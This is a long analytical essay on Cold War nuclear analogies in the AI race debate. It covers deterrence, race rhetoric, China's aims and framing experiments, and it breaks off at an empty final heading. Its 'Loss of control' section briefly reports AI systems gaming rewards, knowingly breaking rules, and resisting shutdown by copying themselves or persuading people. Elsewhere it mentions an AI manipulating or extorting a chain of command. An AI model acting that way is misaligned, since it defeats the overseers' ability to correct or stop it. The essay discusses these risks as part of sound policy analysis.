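# Cold War nuclear images in the AI race debate: scorpions in a bottle, the prisoner's dilemma, the gasoline room and the Sword of Damocles

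## What is being compared when AI development is likened to the nuclear standoff?

During the Cold War nuclear standoff, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other with nuclear weapons. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often compare this standoff with the current competition to build ever more capable AI systems. Some borrow a particular image from the period: two scorpions in a bottle, the prisoner's dilemma, a room awash in gasoline, or a sword hanging by a thread. Many more make the comparison only in general terms, as a contest between great powers over a dangerous technology.

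*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history or strategy for lessons about governing AI. Those works point to similarities between the two fields: both have civil and military uses, could harm whole societies, and involve rivalry between great powers. The differences are also well known. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, and people disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. That seems right for policies, but an inaccurate image is a bigger problem because it misdescribes the situation itself and so leads to wrong advice.

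### From American monopoly to standoff

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and for four years no other state had the weapon. The monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb much like the one dropped on Nagasaki, according to George Mason University Libraries' *Ever Present Fear of Atomic Attack and Atomic Energy*. The Soviet government did not announce the test, but American aircraft detected radioactivity from the explosion, and the public learned of it on 23 September from the *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (1949).

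A standoff required a way to deliver the bomb as well as a successful test. By 1955 Soviet bombers could strike the heart of North America, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ingredients of Effective Deterrence*, and from 1957 Soviet missile technology advanced faster than Americans had expected. In July 1961 President John F. Kennedy heard a secret briefing on a hypothetical Soviet surprise attack that would have killed between 48 and 71 million Americans outright, according to excerpts published by the National Security Archive (2014).

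By then, Pentagon analysts had concluded that striking first would not save either country. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* quotes a December 1960 study, which found that both sides should be able to keep a retaliatory force that the other could not neutralise "without a major technological breakthrough". Much of the argument about AI and nuclear weapons is about whether AI could be that breakthrough. Kennedy agreed with the analysts, saying in a conversation recorded in December 1962, part of the National Security Archive's *Meeting on the Defense Budget*, that the United States could not strike first without taking "an inordinate amount of damage".

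Five terms from these years recur in the AI debate.

**Deterrence** means preventing an act by making a rival expect to lose more than it would gain. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons, and that 400 would have been enough to destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. A Soviet leader considering an attack had to weigh that loss against any possible gain. McNamara added that the rival also had to believe that the weapons existed and that their owner was willing to use them.

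A **first strike** is an attack meant to disarm a rival, and a **second strike** is the retaliation the rival can still deliver afterward. Submarines are the clearest example of a second-strike weapon. In 1967, a Soviet first strike might have wrecked American bomber bases and missile silos, but the United States also had 41 Polaris submarines with a total of 656 missile launchers. Most of these submarines were underwater at any given moment and could have fired back.

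**Mutual assured destruction (MAD)** is a condition in which each side can destroy the other even if the other attacks first. The United States had this ability through its submarines, and the Soviet Union gained it by spreading out its missiles and putting them in hardened silos. In a declassified paper held by the National Security Archive, American officials judged that this Soviet build-up had given Moscow a deterrent it could trust. Neither government could then start a nuclear war and expect its own country to survive.

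A **security dilemma** is a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke them to respond. The standard account is Robert Jervis's article *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Its claim that states with compatible goals can still end up in competition and at war is central to Jervis's work, according to *The Security Dilemma Revisited*. Missile defence is an example. Late in 1966 McNamara, in a *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson, advised against building a shield to protect American cities from a heavy Soviet attack. A shield harms nobody by itself, but this one would have weakened Soviet retaliation. The Soviet Union would have added missiles until its retaliation was as terrible as before, leaving the United States no safer. In another draft memorandum to Johnson, on the size of the missile and bomber forces, McNamara observed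 that each side seemed to see the other's forces as a potential first-strike threat.

### The competitors in AI and the systems they want to build

A few companies do most frontier AI development. The leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the Chinese ones include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The American and Chinese governments are also involved as regulators and customers, and the US government restricts the sale of advanced chips to China.

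In an AI race, it is hard to tell who is ahead, or by how much. McNamara could give Johnson a table showing 934 American intercontinental missile launchers in 1966 against an estimated 310 to 364 Soviet ones, but nobody can draw up such a table for AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI can't easily be counted like planes and missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore each enter a confrontation expecting to win.

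**Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) does not settle on one definition, but most of those it gives combine human-level performance, a wide range of tasks and some degree of autonomy. **Superintelligence (ASI)** is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. They discuss AGI and ASI together because AGI could do AI research. It might design a better successor, which would design a better one still, so the step from AGI to ASI might be short. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion, and whether it would happen is disputed.

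The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that "superintelligence" is a usable idea at all. He thinks that "vastly exceeds human abilities" is a placeholder for a definition, and that it would be more productive to ask what such a system could *not* do. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. The reply is fair, but it doesn't answer Fearon's practical complaint, because a government cannot plan against a rival to which it ascribes unlimited powers.

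### Three dangers

Three different fears go under the name of an AI race, and it matters which of them a writer has in mind.

One is **being overtaken**. In the extreme case, a rival gains a **decisive strategic advantage**, a lead large enough to dominate all others, including by disabling their means of retaliation. Some analysts think advanced AI could do this by finding every hidden submarine and mobile launcher, or by running an impenetrable missile defence. Fearon thinks a nuclear-armed state would have too many ways to preserve its ability to retaliate. It could cut its command systems off from every network, deploy decoys, or choose its moves by tossing coins in private, which no intelligence could predict. It could also smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities along existing drug routes. The attacker would have to get an enormous number of things right without having rehearsed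 them under real conditions. This is a strong case against a quick disarming strike with anything like present technology. It weakens as the imagined AI grows more powerful, and Fearon admits to having no answer to a system that could manipulate or extort the people in the chain of command.

**War between rivals** is a separate danger because it could happen even if no one is really ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI makes it easier to locate warheads and submarines, every nuclear power has to assume a higher risk of losing its arsenal to a surprise attack. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unjustified fear of this kind could make governments quick to attack in a crisis. But they also see reasons to doubt that war would break out, since policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to picture a state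 going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They think an attack becomes more likely if one side can see that the other's systems are already rapidly improving themselves.

**Loss of control** is an outcome in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and people can no longer correct or stop it. The worry starts with training, where developers reward behaviour that stands in for what they want. Capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward, and Rendall and colleagues cite cases from 2026 in which AI systems knowingly broke rules to get it. Good behaviour in training is also weak evidence of a system's aims, since many different aims would produce the same behaviour. A system with almost any aim has a reason to avoid being switched off, and a superintelligent one could do so by copying itself elsewhere or persuading people to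 leave it on. The likelihood of all this is contested. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review whose author found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that it is zero.

The dangers reinforce one another. Fear of being overtaken can start a war, and it can also lead developers to skimp on safety. But the dangers are distinct, since a company with no competitors could lose control of its system, and two states could fight a war over AI that does exactly what its owners tell it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) treats the AI race and "rogue AIs" as separate sources of catastrophe. It also lists malicious use by terrorists and accidents inside organisations, which images of two hostile superpowers were never meant to cover.

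### The four images and brinkmanship

The table lists the four images by date, along with Thomas Schelling's theory of brinkmanship, a piece of strategic reasoning that often appears with them.

| Image or theory | Author | Date | Occasion | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians; Albert Tucker added the story of the prisoners | 1950 | Research at the RAND Corporation; a lecture by Tucker at Stanford | Each player does better by defecting, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection |
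| Two scorpions in a bottle | J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory | 1953 | Article in *Foreign Affairs* | Either can kill the other, but only by risking its own life |
| Brinkmanship | Thomas Schelling, economist | 1960 and 1966 | The books *The Strategy of Conflict* and *Arms and Influence* | A state can put pressure on a rival by deliberately raising a shared risk that neither fully controls |
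| Nuclear Sword of Damocles | John F. Kennedy, US president | 1961 | Speech to the United Nations General Assembly | Everyone lives under a threat that accident, miscalculation or madness could set off |
| Room awash in gasoline | Carl Sagan, astronomer | 1983 | Television discussion after the film *The Day After* | Two enemies standing in gasoline worry about who has more matches |

The image of the gasoline room comes from Sagan, not Schelling. Schelling illustrated shared danger with climbers roped together at the edge of a cliff.

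### A test for an analogy

An analogy can fit in one respect and fail badly in another. Five questions bring this out:

1. Who are the parties?
2. Which act does the harm?
3. Who suffers it?
4. What restrains the parties?
5. What advice follows?

For example, two supermarkets in the same town might keep undercutting each other, and the local paper might call it a price war. The parties fit well enough, since there are two of them and each wants to beat the other. A price cut takes the place of an attack, and it does hurt the other side. Both supermarkets are also held back by what the fight costs them. But the phrase leaves out the shoppers, who come up under the third question. They correspond to the civilians in a war, yet they benefit from this one. The comparison therefore leads to bad advice, because people who see a war usually want a truce, and a truce between two supermarkets is price-fixing,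 which is bad for shoppers and illegal in most countries.

In the nuclear standoff, the parties are two governments, the harmful act is firing the weapons, and the victims are the populations of both countries and many people elsewhere. Fear of retaliation restrains the parties. The usual advice is to keep the ability to retaliate secure and to avoid anything that might look like preparation for a first strike.

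The comparison is most difficult when it comes to which act causes the harm. A nuclear catastrophe comes from using a weapon, whereas an AI catastrophe might come from building or running a system. Thousands of warheads have sat in silos and submarines for decades without destroying a city, and where deterrence works, it does so by attaching a penalty to firing them. If the danger from AI is loss of control, the harmful act could be a training run in a company's own data centre, with no target and no hostile intent. A threat of retaliation would add little here, because a developer who loses control of a superintelligence is among the victims anyway. Believing that the system is dangerous could restrain the developer, but one who wrongly thinks it safe will go ahead. The Cold War pattern fits better when the danger is war between rivals, since the harmful act is then an attack. The danger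 of being overtaken falls between these two cases, because building the system creates the advantage but a rival is harmed only when somebody uses it.

The number of parties involved is less settled than it was in 1962. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) argues that AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences, some of them irreversible, and resembles it least in how it spreads. Nuclear fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas an AI model can be copied easily once its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, are public. Two governments were able to keep most of the world's warheads for decades, but the number of parties able to build or run a dangerous AI system may not stay small.

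## Who describes AI as a nuclear-style race, and does the description change conduct?

Public debate about an AI race usually concerns only the United States and China, however many parties may one day build dangerous AI. People brought nuclear language into that debate for very different reasons, and some of them were seeking money.

In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a reference to the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later decided this was a sales pitch. The *New Yorker* reported the episode, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* retells it in a history of how American companies have used the threat of China.

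### Warnings and the "Oppenheimer moment"

Scientists used the comparison to alarm people. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement used nuclear war only as a measure of how bad things could get, and did not mention a rival or a race.

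In July 2023 Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* opened, and Nolan told interviewers that leading AI researchers were calling the present their "Oppenheimer moment". By September people at AI companies were describing themselves as "modern-day Robert Oppenheimers", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), and superintelligence had come up in congressional hearings and at the UN Security Council. The Carnegie Endowment also saw an effect on policy in the British government's decision to centre its coming AI summit on safety, a word often associated with fears of superintelligence, rather than on privacy, jobs or human rights.

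People can use the phrase "Oppenheimer moment" to argue for either building AI weapons or limiting them, because Oppenheimer first built the bomb and then argued for limits on it. Within days of the release of the film *Oppenheimer*, Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, argued in a *New York Times* essay titled "Our Oppenheimer Moment" that American engineers should press ahead with building AI weapons.

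### Calls to win

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for winning the race in his essay "Situational Awareness" (June 2024). He compared the step from AGI to superintelligence with the step from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb, and called for a trillion dollars' worth of data centres and power supply to beat China. As part of this case, he argued that a country with a comfortable lead could give up some of it to make its systems safe, whereas a country in a close race could not.

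Rendall and colleagues find several gaps in this plan. Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would not attack while the United States pulled ahead, and that Washington could then frighten Beijing into accepting its terms or overthrow the Chinese government with bearable losses. The plan also needs an American government that would use its lead to work on safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign of one. An American monopoly might also help a dictator at home. These objections are serious, but they don't weaken Aschenbrenner's point about narrow leads.

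In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The original project is an awkward model for a race. American scientists began it because they feared a German bomb, but Germany had given up on a full-scale bomb programme in 1942, and the Americans continued even after Allied investigators discovered this in late 1944.

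The Trump administration has mostly talked about winning the AI race without mentioning nuclear weapons. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring a race for global dominance and cites the space race as a precedent. In September 2026 Trump wrote that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and, according to Information Age's *Trump doubles down on AI amid calls for slowdown* (2026), dismissed calls to slow down from Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk. About a week later he rejected "globalist" control of AI and promised that the United States would keep racing, as Datoc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*. By then the description of AI as a race no longer depended on the companies that had spread it, since Trump kept using it even after Altman, who had once warned officials of a Chinese Manhattan Project, asked for a slowdown.

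Talk of a winner also fits the nuclear precedent badly, since the American monopoly on the bomb soon gave way to a standoff.

### Opposite advice from the same history

In March 2026 Erik Torenberg of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz used the Oppenheimer story to argue against the scientists. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026) recalls the meeting at which Oppenheimer told President Truman that he had blood on his hands. In the film *Oppenheimer*, Truman answers that the people of Hiroshima care who dropped the bomb, not who built it. Torenberg imagines that a private company had built the bomb in 1945 and would sell it to Truman only with a switch that disarmed it over cities. He was criticizing Anthropic, which was resisting the government's demands for military access to its models. He concludes that the only choice left is whom to entrust with such weapons, not whether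 to build them, and he would entrust them to the American government.

If an AI model is a weapon of that kind, he has a point, since few people would want a company's board to decide how a country fights. But Truman's retort holds only if the danger lies in using the weapon. If the danger is losing control of the system, it matters a great deal who built it and how carefully. Torenberg's firm had earlier paid for a campaign against a California law that addressed this.

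In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Dodge and Hochberg reject arms control, starting from AI's potential to amplify a state's power. Rendall and colleagues, who know the same nuclear history, want Washington and Beijing to work together on safety. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang draw on the Cold War to propose deterrence by sabotage. Much of the disagreement depends on whether a writer most fears being overtaken, which makes a treaty look like a trap, or losing control of AI, which makes an unchecked American lead look like part of the problem.

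People who agree that there is a race and that America must win it still give opposite advice. Amodei wants tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, so that democracies build powerful AI first. The chipmaker Nvidia calls the controls misguided and says that America wins by sharing its technology. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, took Nvidia's side, arguing that Chinese AI should run on American chips rather than Chinese ones. Amodei defines winning as building a very powerful system first, while Sacks defines it as having the world run on American technology. Transformer points out that cutting off China's chips makes much less sense under Sacks's definition.

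### Who promotes the story?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, concludes in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2026) that the narrative of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues think some of these actors probably believe it, while others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat.

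The fullest evidence is in "When the Chips Are Down", an April 2026 paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. It traces the history of how the technology industry has used the race with China to promote its policies, including export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. The Transformer article, written by one of the four, draws on the paper and compares public statements with what each speaker stood to gain.

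Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators in 2018 that restricting work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 a website that Andreessen Horowitz paid for warned Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests of powerful models before release, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the AI Action Plan and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Scale AI and Palantir warned of China while seeking military work, and both won large contracts.

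Beliefs about AGI have shaped policy alongside commercial interest. The Biden administration's chip controls grew partly out of a belief that AGI was near and that whoever reached it first would dominate. People worried about catastrophic risk helped to spread that belief, and several of them worked at research centres funded by the foundation Open Philanthropy. Transformer discloses that the same foundation, since renamed, is its main funder.

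This kind of history can show who said what and how they benefited, but it is much weaker on whether officials would have acted differently without the story. For example, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his stated objection was that it covered only the largest models and ignored how risky their uses were. American alarm also had a real starting point in 2017, when China's State Council announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews the wider literature and puts more weight on officials and policy commentators, who see AI as a matter of national security because it has military as well as civilian uses.

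Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding is also limited to a race to superintelligence. Chinese state media readily discuss who is ahead in AI generally. *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) reports that when DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the state news agency Xinhua celebrated it for putting China in front.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Most of the public evidence suggests that China isn't racing to build AGI. The government's main blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with demographic change, and mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 goes a little further, but commits the government only to "explore development paths" for general AI. According to Transformer, China's top planning agency compares AI with the steam engine and electricity rather than with a weapon.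 President Xi Jinping's public language is also cooperative. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he called for AI to be "a symphony of international cooperation", though he was also promoting a new Chinese-backed organisation at the time.

Governments do not always publish their aims, so spending and hardware are better evidence than speeches. Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that say they want AGI, has raised around $2 billion from investors and its stock market flotation, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. A state project to reach AGI by the American method would need huge numbers of chips in one place. That would be hard to hide, and Beijing has made no concerted move to gather them. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent.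 The advisers do see a race to AGI, but they think it is between American companies.

The best contrary evidence comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its researchers agree that China is ahead in putting AI to practical use, but they find that the state has not cut back its support for AGI research. Besides large models like DeepSeek's, China funds other routes to AGI: AI modelled on the brain, systems that connect brains to computers, and "embodied" AI that learns by acting in the physical world. Several leading Chinese scientists consider embodied AI the most likely route to an early form of AGI. Anyone who looks only for giant data centres could therefore miss much of the effort.

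Beijing may also come to see the stakes as Washington does. Henrietta Levin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quoted in Gulf News' *What the US–China race for AI dominance means for energy security*, says both capitals increasingly believe AI could be the dominant factor in their rivalry, but she thinks China is concentrating on applications. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction of Chinese work to both government policy and constraints on the industry. A country that wanted to race but lacked the chips would look much like one that didn't want to, so China's present restraint is weak evidence of what it would do with more computing power.

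China wants to lead in AI and supports research towards AGI, but there is no public evidence that it has a crash programme to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate other countries. Such a programme is the threat that would justify an American Manhattan Project for AI.

### Can talk of a race start one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh separated the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race, and argued that the rhetoric is harmful even if nobody is racing yet. Leaders who believe that a rival is rushing for a decisive lead become less willing to talk to it and more willing to cut corners. The rival sees this, concludes that a race is on, and speeds up, so a claim that was false at first becomes true.

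The "missile gap" of 1958 to 1961 is a good test, because historians now know both what Americans believed and what the Soviet Union had. After the launch of Sputnik in 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In August 1958 US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Kennedy, then a senator, warned of a coming gap that month and campaigned on it in 1960. The gap was actually in America's favour. In September 1961, using the first spy satellite photographs, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers, still more than the true number of about four.

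But the false alarm did not directly cause the build-up. McNamara told reporters in February 1961, weeks after taking office, that he saw no missile gap. Kennedy sped up the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes anyway, and the Minuteman force eventually reached 1,000. In his 1967 speech on deterrence, McNamara explained that the Soviet Union had few missiles in 1961 but could have built many. The administration did not know whether the Soviets would, so it prepared for the worst. He said that with better information, the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. He thought the later Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one.

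The missile gap therefore supports only part of the argument. Both countries were building missiles before anyone used the phrase, so talk did not start the race, and some of the misleading talk came from Khrushchev himself. The talk did add to pressure for a bigger build-up than the facts required. But uncertainty about the rival's next move kept the programmes growing after the error was discovered, and this is the more worrying lesson for AI. Satellites could settle an argument about launchers, but nothing comparable exists for AI, so a mistaken belief that China is about to pull ahead could last much longer.

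Liu and Widder describe a similar loop in AI policy. They compared American government texts, Chinese state media and online discussion in both countries about DeepSeek, which had trained R1 on H800 chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export controls on sales to China. American officials took DeepSeek's success as a sign that companies were getting around the controls and that they needed tightening. Xinhua's website presented it as proof that the controls had failed and that Chinese companies should rely on themselves. Each reading encouraged policies that would make the other country's reading look right. The comparison is convincing about how officials argue, but it cannot show how much those arguments affected what they did. The controls date from 2022, and The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes two years of steady additions before DeepSeek's success.

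In May 2026 the race seemed to change a decision directly. Trump called off an executive order on AI hours before he was due to sign it, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026). The order would have set up a voluntary system for the government to see AI models before their release. But some of the people who spoke to Nextgov for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) attributed the decision to several technology executives being unable to come to the ceremony, so the race may have been only an acceptable justification.

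Other American conduct does not look much like racing. The US government has repeatedly loosened its chip controls and allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that it has not consistently adopted a racing posture. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction".

Describing AI as a race has not stopped the two governments from talking, either. Days after Trump's remarks about "globalist" control, he and Xi agreed to set up what CBS News called a safety channel in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence" here means AI as a whole, because Trump dislikes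 the term "artificial intelligence" and uses this one instead. The Chinese government's announcement says "AI". A headline in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compared the new channel to the nuclear hotline, so the Cold War also supplied a model for cooperation.

The damage may be greater inside China. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, just after the AI Action Plan came out, a Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line about global dominance made it very hard for people there to argue for safety rules. This is one person's remark, but it fits the mechanism Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had in mind.

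### Experiments on the word "race"

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested arguments about an AI arms race in a survey experiment with 2,000 American adults in June 2018, reported in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). All respondents read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing else, while three other groups each read a different short news article. One article urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China, another quoted Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war, and the third quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

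Respondents then judged two proposals, one to invest more in military AI even if it made the arms race worse, and one to cooperate with China even if the United States lost some of its advantages. Neither the call to stay ahead nor Hawking's appeal made much difference, but the warning about war reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. Respondents saw little conflict between the proposals, and many supported both. Because the control group had also read about an arms race, the experiment could not measure the effect of the phrase "arms race" by itself.

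In a 2017 study of 3,000 Americans, Stephen Flusberg, Teenie Matlock and Paul Thibodeau compared the effects of describing a "war" and a "race" against climate change. Those who read about a war saw more urgency and risk, and were more willing to change their own behaviour, than those who read about a race. The result may not carry over to an AI race with China, because a race against climate change has no human opponent.

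Evidence on whether metaphors in general change people's opinions is mixed. In a 2011 study by Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky, people read about crime in an imaginary city. In one version of the experiment, 71% of those who read that crime was a "beast" wanted tougher enforcement, against 54% of those who read that it was a "virus". Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers ran four follow-up experiments in 2014, adding a version with no metaphor, and found no effect of the metaphor.

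Labels have a clearer effect on people's behavior when they depend on one another. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) had Stanford students play a prisoner's dilemma for money, calling it the "Wall Street Game" for some and the "Community Game" for others. The rules and payoffs were identical. In the first round, about a third of the students cooperated in the Wall Street Game and about two-thirds in the Community Game.

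Tore Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) then used a similar pair of names to look for the reason. The difference disappeared when the players moved in turn and the second could see what the first had done. The name had changed what players expected of each other rather than made them nicer. If the same holds for governments, which are not students playing for small sums, calling AI a race does most harm when neither side can see what the other is building.

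## Are rival AI developers like Oppenheimer's two scorpions in a bottle?

J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote about two scorpions in a bottle because he thought Americans did not understand the arms race. He had studied it in 1952 as chair of a State Department panel on disarmament, whose members included Vannevar Bush, the organiser of American wartime science, and Allen Dulles, soon to be director of the CIA. The panel argued for postponing the first test of a hydrogen bomb, but the United States went ahead on 1 November 1952, setting off a device with about 700 times the force of the bomb it had dropped on Hiroshima. In its secret final report of January 1953, the panel urged the government to be more open with the public about nuclear weapons.

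Oppenheimer then made that case himself, as far as secrecy rules allowed, in a lecture in February 1953. He published it in *Foreign Affairs* that July and reprinted it in *The Open Mind* (1955).

### Why a lead in bombs stops mattering

Oppenheimer (1953), in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, summed up official policy as keeping ahead of the enemy. He guessed that the Soviet Union was about four years behind, with a programme perhaps half the size the American one had been four years earlier. This lead did not comfort him. Looking ten years ahead, he wrote that the twenty-thousandth American bomb "will not in any deep strategic sense offset their two-thousandth". If two thousand bombs can destroy a country, owning ten times as many does not protect it.

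His numbers were about right. By the usual estimates, the United States passed 20,000 warheads in about 1961, when the Soviet Union had somewhat more than 2,000.

A page later, Oppenheimer wrote that he expected each power would soon be able to end the other's civilisation. The two "may be likened to two scorpions in a bottle", each able to kill the other "but only at the risk of his own life". At the time, the Soviet Union had officially produced only three atomic explosions, and he thought the delivery methods that were hardest to intercept would not work between continents for some time. Japan, France and Britain had no such distance to protect them.

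Oppenheimer meant the image as a warning, though it is easy to read it as a picture of stable deterrence. He thought the two powers would be able to destroy each other long before anyone could reasonably hope for a political settlement. The first American proposals for international control of atomic energy, including the Baruch Plan of 1946, had failed years earlier. He also worried about American war plans, which committed the country rather rigidly to a massive nuclear assault at the start of a war.

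Oppenheimer's first remedy was candour. He wanted the government to publish roughly how many weapons it had, what they would do, how fast the numbers were changing and where the enemy stood. Secrecy was already producing mistakes. A former president, unnamed but plainly Truman, had publicly doubted the evidence for the Soviet bomb, and an Air Defense Command officer had said that American policy was to protect the striking force but not really the country. Oppenheimer thought such follies happened because even the people who knew the facts had nobody to discuss them with. To the objection that publication would inform the Soviets, he replied that they probably knew these things already, and that it was good for peace if they did. He accepted that knowledge might tempt some Americans to despair or to preventive war, but he thought ignorance more dangerous, since a country that refused to look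 at the danger might back into it.

Oppenheimer also proposed sharing the facts with allies and improving air defence. The Air Force's chief expected the defences of the time to stop 20 to 30% of an attack at best.

### How likely must the return sting be?

Oppenheimer's comparison depends on three conditions. Each scorpion must be able to kill the other. The victim must live long enough to sting back, because otherwise the attacker risks nothing. Neither must be able to leave the bottle, because otherwise the more frightened one would leave.

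The second condition is less demanding than it looks. Oppenheimer wrote of a "risk" to the attacker's life, not of certain death, and a little arithmetic shows why a risk can be enough. Suppose that a strike gains 100 if the victim cannot retaliate and costs 1,000 if it can. (The numbers are invented.) If the chance of retaliation is *p*, the attacker can expect

100 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000 × *p* = 100 − 1,100*p*.

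This is positive only if *p* is below 1/11, or about 9%. At a 5% chance of retaliation the attacker gains 45 on average, but at 20% it loses 120, so even a 20% chance of hitting back protects the victim from a rational attacker. With a harsher punishment, such as a loss of 10,000, a 1% chance would be enough.

But the calculation assumes that an attacker who holds back loses nothing. Suppose instead that it sees an even chance of being struck and losing 1,000 if it waits, so waiting is worth −500. Striking is now the better choice whenever the chance of retaliation is below about 55%. The attacker has become more afraid of waiting, even though the victim's weapons are as good as before. Much of the disagreement about AI is about this second calculation.

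### Which AI developers have a sting?

Applications of the scorpion image to AI are hard to find. Writers mostly argue from mutual assured destruction or the second strike. For instance, Goldstein and Salib (2025) ask in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* whether AGI will break the deterrence that kept the superpowers from total war. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* does quote Oppenheimer, but from a 1946 speech. These arguments still depend on Oppenheimer's three conditions.

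In June 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson described two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers (Ferguson, 2026). Oppenheimer's image fits the companies poorly. OpenAI and Anthropic can take each other's customers and staff, but neither can destroy the other with a single attack, and a company that loses the race cannot retaliate against the winner. Either could also quit the race, but quitting would not protect its staff from a rival's dangerous system, so the image of a shared bottle still applies.

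The United States and China fit the image much better, since both have nuclear weapons and would be scorpions even without AI. But AI might allow one of them to remove the other's sting, its ability to retaliate. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and security, said on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that both the risks and the stakes of the competition depend on whether this happens. If nuclear deterrence lasts, even a country far ahead in AI will have to limit what it demands of a nuclear-armed rival. If AI undermines deterrence, the leader could threaten and dominate everyone else.

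### A sprint instead of a stalemate

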